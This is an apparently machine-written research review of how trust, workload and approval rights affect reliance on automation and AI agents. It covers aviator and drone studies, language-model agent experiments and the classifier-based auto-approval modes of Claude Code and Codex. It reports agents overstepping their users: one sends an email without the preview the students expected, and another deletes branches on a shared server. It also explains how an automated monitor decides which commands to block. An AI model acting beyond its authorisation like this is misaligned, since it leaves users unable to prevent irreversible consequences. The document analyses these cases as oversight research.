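Participants who had read about the attack reported similarly low trust in the software under low and high workloads, but those with the high workload accepted 50% more recommendations. Among participants who had not read about the attack, workload made almost no difference to acceptance, perhaps because they already accepted most recommendations.

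Trust and acceptance were still correlated, at 0.68 across all 40 people. Much of that correlation comes from the warning, which lowered both, but Daly's figures imply a correlation of about 0.44 even among people with the same briefing and load.

The evidence that load matters more when trust is low is borderline. Daly found that the rise in acceptance from 42% to 62% under suspicion was significant, but the claim depends on whether that 20-point rise is reliably larger than the 2-point rise without suspicion. A test based on the thesis's published averages gives p ≈ 0.055. The evidence that load raised acceptance overall is stronger (p ≈ 0.02). Some of the rise may come from the menu command, which let hurried participants accept several recommendations at once without reading any of them.

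### Aviators with four tasks at once

Ranes and colleagues found no link between stated trust and use of automation among 17 US Army aviators. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor a system and handle communications at once. Each task had its own automation, which was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The researchers called it delegation when an aviator switched the automation on unprompted, and compliance when the aviator did so after an on-screen prompt that appeared when performance dropped. They measured reliance by how long the automation stayed on.

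The aviators filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire after every trial. Their answers didn't predict delegation, compliance or reliance, and neither did their general inclination to trust technology (p-values from 0.39 to 0.99). The automation's reliability also had no significant effect on their use of it.

This is weak evidence that trust is irrelevant, because a study of 17 people can reliably detect only correlations between people of about 0.63 or more. It would usually have missed a correlation of 0.44, the size found in Daly's groups. The type of automation may matter too. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes automation that is always present, like Daly's recommendations, from automation that someone has to switch on, like the aviators'. People's dependence on the always-present kind is known to vary with trust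 and other factors.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed a larger set of studies that measured both and also found a low average correlation between them across people. When researchers made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. In Holland and colleagues' study, by contrast, use changed with reliability while trust stayed flat, so a given change in trust doesn't correspond to a fixed change in dependence.

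Task type predicted the aviators' behaviour better than trust did. They delegated resource management in 87% of trials and tracking in 75%, but communications in only 37% and system monitoring in 35%. Resource management and tracking need continuous attention, so delegating them frees more attention than delegating the other two.

Workload predicted whether the aviators followed a prompt. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they did and 15.9 when they didn't. This may be because busy people are more likely to accept help, or because switching on the automation and watching it added work. The researchers also varied the order of difficulty levels within trials, which had no significant effect on use. But this was a poor test of workload, because both orders (3-9-6-9-3 and 9-3-9-6-9) mixed easy and hard phases and had similar averages (6 and 7.2). Comparing prompts in the hardest phases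 with prompts in the easiest would be a better test.

Delegation was more strongly associated with sustained reliance than compliance was, with coefficients of 0.309 and 0.193. Ranes and colleagues conclude that operators keep automation on longer when using it was their own idea. They may be right, but they report no test of the difference between the coefficients. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference has p ≈ 0.08. Timing could also produce the gap. An aviator can delegate a task in the first second of a trial, but a prompt comes only after performance has dropped, when less of the five-minute trial remains.

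Each 10% increase in use of the automation improved the aviators' scores by about one point but didn't reduce their workload ratings (p = 0.957). The researchers suggest that the aviators kept monitoring tasks they had handed over. If so, the length of time the automation is on is a poor measure of how much operators rely on it without checking.

### Search-and-rescue operators with time to check

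In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023), Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues asked 28 participants to rate their trust during and after missions in which they used drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Participants had four drones in two of the 12-minute missions, and eight drones and an area about twice as large in the other two. The system recommended flight paths, alternating every three minutes between useful ones and ones that might lead a drone out of the area or through smoke. Participants pressed keys to raise or lower their trust rating on a scale from 1 to 5, and a prompt flashed 30 seconds after each rating. Many ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them, which may have added to their workload.

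With eight drones, participants found 83% of survivors instead of 91%, but neither their trust nor their responses to recommendations changed significantly. The lower score may have little to do with workload, because the same 20 survivors were spread over a larger area. Workload rose only from 50.6 to 57.3 on the NASA-TLX (p = 0.057), so participants may never have been busy enough to stop checking.

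The operators checked often, reading 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations before deciding. Hartzler and colleagues attribute this to the low workload. The result fits the idea that people with spare attention check an agent's recommendations regardless of how much they trust it, but it doesn't show them checking an agent they trusted highly. In the first three minutes of a mission, average trust was 2.98 out of 5 when the recommendations were good and 2.66 when they were poor.

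When participants responded to a set of suggested paths without reading it, they rejected it 96 times and accepted it 23 times. Accepting was a poor choice because the system then picked one of the two to four paths at random. Rejecting was just as quick, and the drone carried on. A heavier workload in this simulation might therefore have produced more unread rejections, the opposite of Daly's result, without any change in trust.

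Participants in this study accepted more recommendations unread when their current trust rating was higher. The statistical test overstates how certain this link between trust and behaviour is, because it treats 749 responses from 28 people as independent. The researchers found no meaningful correlation between trust and mission performance.

### Better routine work and worse failures

A more automated system should leave operators more time to check it, but in the tradeoff model that Wickens defends, more automation also makes failures worse. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Three of the four had tested it in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation.

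| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Operators' grasp of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures are averages of Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how consistently one ranking follows another. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions using the differences that were significant. The +0.51 therefore means that more automation usually improved routine performance, but it doesn't measure how much.

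The effect on workload is the least certain. Workload ratings fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no trend in four. The meta-analysis gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the average, but its t-value of −1.28 from 12 experiments corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that research on partly automated cars has also produced mixed results.

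The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, though the second figure appears to come from only two of the six.

"Breakdown" here means that the automation stopped and operators had to do its task by hand, as they would if the drones' labelling software crashed halfway through a mission. Following a wrong recommendation is a different failure, which the meta-analysis counted as a sign that operators had lost track of the situation. The meta-analysis didn't include trust, so it can't show whether operators lost track because they trusted the automation or because they spent the time it saved on something else.

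Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and Jamieson and Skraaning had already doubted that such results carry over to complex systems. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then tested the predictions with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews understood the situation better with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and failures didn't appear.

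Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested a failure in the plant, not in the automation. The automation, which guided crews through test procedures, kept working while a valve failed to close, and a more automated guide might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also objected that the study had no measure of routine performance, and that it tested whether crews knew which readings mattered rather than what the readings were. Eight crews in each condition might be too few to show an effect, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved.

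The objection about the valve is convincing, so the simulator study hardly tests what happens when automation fails. Having too few crews could explain why predicted effects did not appear, but not why there was an improvement where a decline was predicted. That result therefore depends on whether the measure was sound. Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the effect applies to complex real work.

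### When checking less is reasonable

Researchers often call it complacency when operators miss the errors of a system that is usually right. But complacency means checking too little, and a missed error doesn't prove that. Checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than it saves on average:

*k* < (1 − *r*) × *d* × *L*,

where *k* is the cost of one check, *r* is the agent's reliability, *d* is the chance that the check catches an error if there is one, and *L* is the cost of an error that nobody catches.

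In an example with invented figures, a coding agent is right 92% of the time, and the programmer catches 80% of the errors in the edits she reviews. Each review takes her five minutes. When she is busy, it also delays urgent work, which is as bad for her as losing another ten minutes.

| Agent's edit | Cost of a missed error | Programmer | Cost of checking | Average saving | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
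| Wording of a menu | 40 min | Idle | 5 min | 2.6 min | No |
| Search function | 2 hours | Idle | 5 min | 7.7 min | Yes |
| Search function | 2 hours | Busy | 15 min | 7.7 min | No |
| Database migration | 10 hours | Busy | 15 min | 38.4 min | Yes |

Her trust in the agent is the same in every row. Skipping the check would be complacent in the second or fourth row but not in the first or third, even though she would miss some errors there too. An observer who saw her review the search function on Monday and approve it without review on Friday might think she had come to trust the agent more, when she was just busier.

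Too much trust can also lead to complacency. If she believes the agent is right 97% of the time, checking the search function appears to save only 2.9 minutes on average, so she skips a check she should make. Her confidence in the output isn't necessarily a sign that it is good. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that people who were more comfortable delegating to AI before a session were much more confident in the output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but the output was no more complete or valid. An occasional check is worth more than the calculated saving because she also learns how reliable the agent is.

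The answer also depends on whose time and risk are counted. If the drone operator skips a check, she saves herself a few seconds, but the soldiers in the convoy bear most of the risk. Holding her accountable gives her a reason to consider that risk, but it also adds to her work. Software practitioners interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said they put extra effort into verifying AI output because they had to answer for it. One, who read the results line by line, said that AI had not eased the mental load.

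*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a similar test to existing data from a flight simulation. It calculated a penalty for the way participants divided their attention and compared it with the penalty for the best possible strategy. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they improved over time. Complacency should make monitoring worse as people get used to the automation, so the paper concludes that complacency doesn't explain their poor monitoring. That conclusion depends on the penalties in the model, which made the best strategy the same however reliable the automation was, whereas reliability matters a great deal in the formula above.

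Designers can reduce complacency by making checks easier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) argues that cited sources make a chatbot's answers easier to check, while explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. In one experiment it reviews, explanations led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and to rely more on incorrect answers.

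Two US Army experiments found similar limits. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a three-vehicle convoy with an agent that suggested route changes. In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but adding ambiguous information made them more complacent. In the second, participants also had information about the suggested route, and the agent's reasoning made little difference, perhaps because they could compare the two routes themselves.

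## Experiments that vary approval rights in language-model agents

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 450 people in the United States used an agent that asked for permission always, never, or only when it detected sensitive information. People trusted the agent that always asked about as much as the one that never asked. Selective asking raised trust, but only when the agent had access to secrets that it could reveal.

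### An agent that speaks for its user

Participants first listed facts about themselves, including three that they wanted to hide from colleagues or relatives, such as a therapy appointment or credit card debt. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then took their place in a text chat about either the week's work or a family trip. Software played the two other people in the chat. The agent wrote five messages. If a colleague suggested a workshop the next day, for example, it might reply that its user was seeing a therapist then.

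The researchers also varied whether the agent had all the participant's facts, only those the participant was willing to share, or none. Combined with the three levels of autonomy, this made nine groups of 50 participants. A second model checked every message for secrets, and its warnings looked the same in all groups. Afterwards, participants answered 12 questions about trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

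Zhang and colleagues report that selective asking raised trust by 0.49 points compared with constant asking, and that never asking lowered it by a non-significant 0.09. Their statistical model lets the effect of autonomy depend on what the agent knows, so both figures apply only to agents that knew everything. Adding the model's interaction terms gives the effects for the other groups:

| What the agent knew | Trust when it asked selectively | Trust when it never asked |
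|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.49 | −0.09 |
| Only what the user would share | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| Nothing about the user | −0.10 | −0.32 |

*Differences from an agent that always asked and knew the same facts.*

Averaged over the three rows, selective asking raised trust by only 0.05 points, probably because the agents in the lower two rows had no secrets to give away. According to the study's counts of warnings, the selective agents in those rows never stopped to ask, so they differed from the agents that never asked only in what the researchers had told participants about them. Telling users that an agent will ask when necessary apparently doesn't raise trust if they never see it ask. Trust was 0.22 points higher for the selective agent in the bottom row but 0.21 points lower in the middle one.

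The gain in the top row is uncertain too. It comes from comparing two separate groups of 50 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.93. If the true gain is 0.49, a second experiment of the same size would have only about a 60% chance of finding a significant effect.

Trust was similar in the agents that always asked and those that never asked. This resembles the drone experiment's null result and is about as inconclusive. Among agents that knew everything, never asking could have lowered trust by half a point or raised it by a third of a point without this experiment detecting it.

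Whether the agent knew participants' secrets affected their trust more than when it asked for approval. Among participants whose agent always asked, trust was 0.88 points higher if the agent didn't know their secrets. This supports the explanation that trust follows the performance people see, because an agent that doesn't know a secret can't reveal it.

### Why selective asking might feel like more control

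Participants also rated their control over their personal information on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those whose agent knew everything, selective asking raised this rating by 0.48 points compared with constant asking, although it gave them a say over fewer messages. Each extra point of perceived control went with 0.42 more points of trust, so perceived control would account for

0.48 × 0.42 ≈ 0.20

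of the 0.49-point gain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that selective asking works "exclusively" by improving perceived control. That is too strong, because the estimated effect through perceived usefulness was also 0.20. The only difference is that the confidence interval for control narrowly excludes zero (0.01 to 0.39) and the one for usefulness narrowly includes it (−0.01 to 0.42).

Neither figure establishes causation, because participants rated control, usefulness and trust in the same questionnaire after the chat. Trusting the agent may have made some participants feel more in control.

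Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and undermine their sense of autonomy. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, since the agent that always asked made only five requests, compared with an average of about two for the selective one. Participants whose agent always asked but didn't know their secrets were the most likely to feel in control (86% did), so approving every message didn't in itself make people feel powerless.

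Trust may instead have risen because the selective agent looked more competent. It sent harmless messages by itself and stopped at the ones that revealed a secret, which suggests that it could tell them apart. An agent that asks about every message cannot show this. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have an agent ask about two messages at random, with the same warnings as before. If trust rose just as much, the reason would be that people had fewer requests to deal with, not that the agent stopped at the right messages.

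### Who noticed the leaks

For all 150 participants whose agent had access to all their information, the agent revealed at least one of their secrets in a message. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the messages had contained any sensitive information.

| | Always asked | Asked selectively | Never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a leak, of 50 | 31 (62%) | 34 (68%) | 29 (58%) |
| Recognised one and removed a secret, of 50 | 30 (60%) | 28 (56%) | Not possible |

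Zhang and colleagues say that selective asking helped users identify leaks, but the differences could easily be due to chance. A chi-squared test on the three groups gives p ≈ 0.58. Only three more people identified leaks with selective asking than with constant asking (p ≈ 0.53), and the experiment would have needed almost 1,000 people per group to detect a difference of that size reliably. In the second row, slightly more people removed a secret when the agent always asked than when it asked selectively, though this difference could also easily be due to chance.

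The low overall rate is better evidence. More than a third of participants said the messages contained nothing sensitive, although the agent had revealed facts they had recently listed as secret. Warnings and the right to approve every message did not prevent this.

Selective asking also depends on the model that detects secrets. GPT-4o, used in the experiment, caught 316 of the 377 messages that revealed something and raised three false alarms. The researchers later tested newer models on the same messages. GPT-5.5 caught 370 but raised 106 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught 358 and raised 27. A selective agent using GPT-5.5 would miss fewer secrets, but more than a fifth of its requests would be unnecessary. The experiment had too few false alarms to show how they affect trust.

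Participants whose agent revealed a secret without a warning trusted it 0.58 points less than those who got a warning for every leak (p = 0.012). However, the detector has more chances to miss a secret when an agent reveals more of them, so the leaks themselves, rather than the missing warnings, may have lowered trust.

### Planning and carrying out everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) varied whether people could intervene in an agent's planning and in its execution. Their 248 participants each used an agent for six tasks in a simulated environment, such as paying off a credit card or booking flights. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Half the participants could edit the plan, and half could approve, correct or replace each action before the agent took it, which is a consent right. The study assigned these two permissions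 independently, so one group had both and another had neither.

Neither the right to edit the agent's plans nor a say over its actions significantly changed trust in the agent on any of four scales. Most participants used these rights. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who had a say over actions intervened at least once. He and colleagues chose a sample size that would let them reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is half a point on their five-point scale of general trust, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

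Editing plans raised users' mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while checking actions increased their effort. Users who were involved in a stage were also less confident about it. Their involvement did not consistently improve accuracy. The agent achieved a correct result 54% of the time without user involvement, 53% when users only checked the actions, 47% when they only edited the plan and 56% when they did both.

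These averages combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. The plan for a currency exchange put two transactions into a step that could hold only one, so the agent always failed unless someone split the step. Even among people who could split it, only 10–13% got the right result. The plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and the agent working alone succeeded 95% of the time. When users could edit that plan but not the actions, success fell to 75%. In terms of the formula for team performance, users corrected few of the agent's errors and overturned some of its correct decisions.

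After seeing the plan for each task, participants said whether they trusted it to produce the right outcome. The table shows the answers and results of the group that had no say at either stage.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
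| Return flight | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust had very poor resolution, staying between 79% and 94% while accuracy ranged from 0% to 98%. Across the two groups that couldn't edit plans, participants trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones, 87% of the time. He et al. attribute this to the flawed plans' plausibility, since they were well organised and covered most of what the task required.

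Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. He and colleagues count trust as calibrated only if people trust perfect plans and distrust all others, but the flawed credit card plan led to the right result 78% of the time. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Someone who trusted the credit card plan and distrusted the Japan plan would have judged the likely outcomes well but still counted as miscalibrated on both.

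People became more critical once they had seen the results. In the currency task, trust fell from 89% before the agent acted to 52% afterwards. Trust clearly responded to performance, but about half the group still trusted a result that was wrong every time. At least 57% also trusted a wrong result after the Japan trip task, where they could have compared the itinerary with the request.

Participants' general propensity to trust automation predicted their trust in the agent much better than their approval rights did. Propensity had a correlation of 0.70 with general trust in the agent and 0.68 with perceived reliability, but only 0.01 with the share of correct results. The first two figures are probably too high, because participants rated their propensity after using the agent, in the same questionnaire as their trust, and a bad experience could have lowered both ratings. The correlation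 with correct results doesn't have this problem, and it shows that participants more inclined to trust automation got no better results than the rest.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model that newer ones have surpassed, so its success rates are a poor guide to how well current agents perform. The findings about people may still apply. A better model makes fewer errors, but users still can't tell which plans to check if the flawed ones look as convincing as the correct ones.

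A newer experiment again found that a say over the plan helps in a different way from a say over actions. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they became visible. No strategy was best on all the subjective measures, and differences in trust depended on the context. Chen and colleagues conclude from participants' comments that people intervened when they recognised that their judgment was needed. A right to approve actions doesn't help people recognise those moments if it makes every action look equally routine.

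### Students whose agent sent an email without a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) used OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, change files and send email from the user's own computer. The chat agent and the planning agent could not affect anything outside their experiments. Twenty computer science students gave OpenClaw five tasks on a study machine with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

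| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without first showing it to the students, and all 20 objected. One had told it to send the email but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that users accept the agent's work as competent but regret that it acted without their approval. This resembles the explanation that operators lose trust when an agent goes beyond what they agreed to, although here the students had only assumed that the agent would ask first.

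Pochampally and colleagues argue that trust fell because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, rather than because the stakes were high. They note that checking an assignment had higher stakes but didn't lower trust. In that task, however, the agent only recommended which file to submit, and the student could check the recommendation before doing anything irreversible. The comparison therefore shows that people want approval over consequential actions more than over advice. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate irreversibility from the other differences between the two tasks.

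Students also gave the email the lowest rating for success, so worse performance may explain some of the fall in trust. It is a less plausible reason for their wish to approve the email, because few students wanted the agent to ask before making the schedule, which had the next lowest success rating. Researchers could use the existing ratings to check whether students who considered the email a complete success also trusted the agent less on that task.

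Every student did the tasks in the same order with an agent that had the same permissions, so the study shows what approval people wanted but not how getting it would affect their trust. A second group whose agent showed the email before sending it would have tested this.

### Progress reports without any right to approve

A request for approval gives the user information as well as authority, and information alone can raise trust. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) had 45 people sit in a mock-up of a car and give a voice assistant tasks such as finding an address in an email and planning a route there with a charging stop. Sometimes they also had to keep a simulated car in its lane. One version of the assistant announced its plans and intermediate results about every five seconds. The other was silent until it began its final answer, after 18 seconds for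 short tasks and 33 for long ones.

People trusted the assistant more when it reported its progress, by 0.38 standard deviations of the difference between each person's two ratings (p ≈ 0.01). It also seemed faster to them, although both versions finished at the same time. Task load appeared to fall by 0.26 standard deviations, but this result is less certain (p ≈ 0.09 if each of the 45 people counts once).

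Participants had the same authority in both versions. The assistant followed a script and always completed the request, so its performance was also the same. This makes the experiment a fairly clean test of how information affects trust, though only for an assistant that never fails. Progress reports from a real agent would sometimes reveal mistakes, which could lower trust.

The result complicates comparisons between agents that ask and agents that don't. If people trust an agent more when it asks before each step, they may value the power to refuse, or they may just like to know what it is doing. Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this problem because participants saw the messages at every level of autonomy.

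In interviews, the drivers said they would want detailed reports at first, fewer once the assistant had proved reliable, and detailed ones again for unfamiliar or high-stakes requests. They made these predictions about their own behaviour after an hour in a mock-up, and usage data from real products would test them better.

### No right to veto

None of these agents gave people a veto right like the drone operators'.

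| Study | Agent with the fewest checks | What people could do about its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sent every message itself | Watch the chat |
| He and colleagues | Planned and carried out the task itself | Say whether they trusted the plan and the result |
| Pochampally and colleagues | Acted on a request without a preview | Check files afterwards, but not recall the email |
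| Kirmayr and colleagues | Worked silently until its final answer | Wait |

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by He and colleagues compare users who can approve or reject an agent's actions in advance with users who have no rights over those actions. A programmer who can interrupt a coding agent and undo its edits, but doesn't approve them in advance, has a level of control between the two.

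It is hard to guess how much people would trust such an agent. If perceived control matters, people should trust it more when they have a stop button than when they can only watch, even if they rarely press it. But a veto also makes users responsible for noticing errors in time, and more than a third of Zhang and colleagues' participants didn't notice leaks of their own secrets. Someone who missed the chance to stop a message might blame the agent less, or might resent having had only a few seconds to decide.

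The chat experiment would need only small changes to test this. One new group could see each message for ten seconds before the agent sent it, and press a button to block the message. Another could delete messages after the agent sent them. To keep the agent's performance equal, every group should see the same five prepared messages, including the same leaks. Given how much trust varied in the original experiment, each group would need about 220 people to detect a difference of 0.3 points reliably.

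## AI agents that act by default in everyday use

Programmers already use agents that act unless someone stops them, a kind that the experiments on language-model agents did not include. One prominent example is Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Until 2026 it asked for permission before every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), which gave users a consent right. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in March, in which an automated check replaces the user's decision.

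Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode by default from 14 August. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, with a few exceptions, such as organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy rules.

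### How auto mode decides

When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without any check, because she can review and undo the edits later. Most shell commands go to a second model, a classifier, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as working in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, clears most commands. Those it flags get a slower review, in which the classifier reasons about whether the user authorised the action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

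In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code). The agent starts deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on her own machine. Anthropic designed the classifier to block this because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. After a block, the agent gets a reason and usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets permission prompts again.

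For the user, auto mode is close to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If she does nothing, the agent's actions stand, but she can watch, interrupt and often undo them. The scale describes one person and one computer, so it doesn't cover the classifier, which decides in the user's place whether to allow risky commands. Auto mode also asks the user less often than the selective agent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the agent usually responds to a blocked action by making a new attempt instead of asking her.

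By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can act without asking inside a sandbox, which usually restricts it to the current project with network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It needs approval to go further. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a mode in which a separate agent decides whether to approve these actions. In their illustration from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

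OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is true of the rules, but the person who used to answer the requests now sees hardly any of them. Hall notes that OpenAI once kept its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 out of this kind of mode as a precaution.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Before auto mode existed, users could turn off all permission prompts, without any classifier. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

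Anthropic writes that the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", and Digital Watch repeats that reading in its headline, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. But if users simply trusted the agent more, they should have interrupted it less. Anthropic attributes the interruptions to a change in how experienced users supervise. They let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which in this report's terms means exchanging a consent right for a veto right.

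Some increase in interruptions would follow from that exchange alone. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt at a fixed rate in each mode, however experienced they are. The overall rate would then rise from 5% to 9% only if they interrupted 21% of turns with automatic approval and 1% without it:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%, and 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%.

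This calculation is rough because sessions differ in length. Still, a 21-fold difference seems too large, so the change of mode probably explains only part of the rise. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. Anthropic could test the calculation by publishing interruption rates for each mode.

Many interruptions have little to do with mistrust. Users stopped the agent to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. They could do so whether they were watching closely or not watching at all.

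The rise in automatic approval could come from a change in the mix of users, even if no user's habits changed. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Suppose these heavy users use automatic approval in 40% of sessions from their first day, and everyone else does so in 15%. If heavy users account for a fifth of beginners' sessions, the average among beginners is 20%. By 750 sessions only heavy users are left, so the average is 40%.

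Developers seem to differ enough in the autonomy they allow for it to matter which of them keep using an agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about the autonomy they allowed in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first session to their 750th to separate changes in individual users from changes in which users remain.

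Experienced users may also have more approval prompts to answer. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, an instruction from an expert in the task set off 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice. Expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but anyone who gives the agent longer jobs saves more clicks by turning approvals off, whether or not their trust has grown.

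The best sign in the February study that reliance follows performance comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The drop in interventions may not reflect greater trust, since people have fewer reasons to intervene when an agent makes fewer mistakes.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

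Anthropic made the case for changing the default in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Anthropic infers that many users click through the prompts reflexively.

Users may well approve requests carelessly, but a high approval rate is weak evidence that they do, as in the earlier example with 24 requests. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and fatigue can't be the reason. The reviewer's rate and the users' rate aren't directly comparable, though, because the products and the requests differ.

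The comparison with plans has a similar problem. When the agent presents a plan, the user can choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for revision. Users also have more to say about plans than about individual commands. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. A programmer who wants the search function fixed before the menu has a reason to reject a plan that starts with the menu, but she may not care which command the agent uses to list files.

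Developers' own accounts are better evidence of habitual approval. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including commands that delete things and access to secret files. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the careful reviewers who did this may be checking the finished code instead, which would be a sensible use of a right to correct. But a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

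Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people scrutinised an agent depended on their trust in it, but also on the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. Both studies rely on what people say they do, and neither used a representative sample.

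### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a bad request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the purpose. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

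| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
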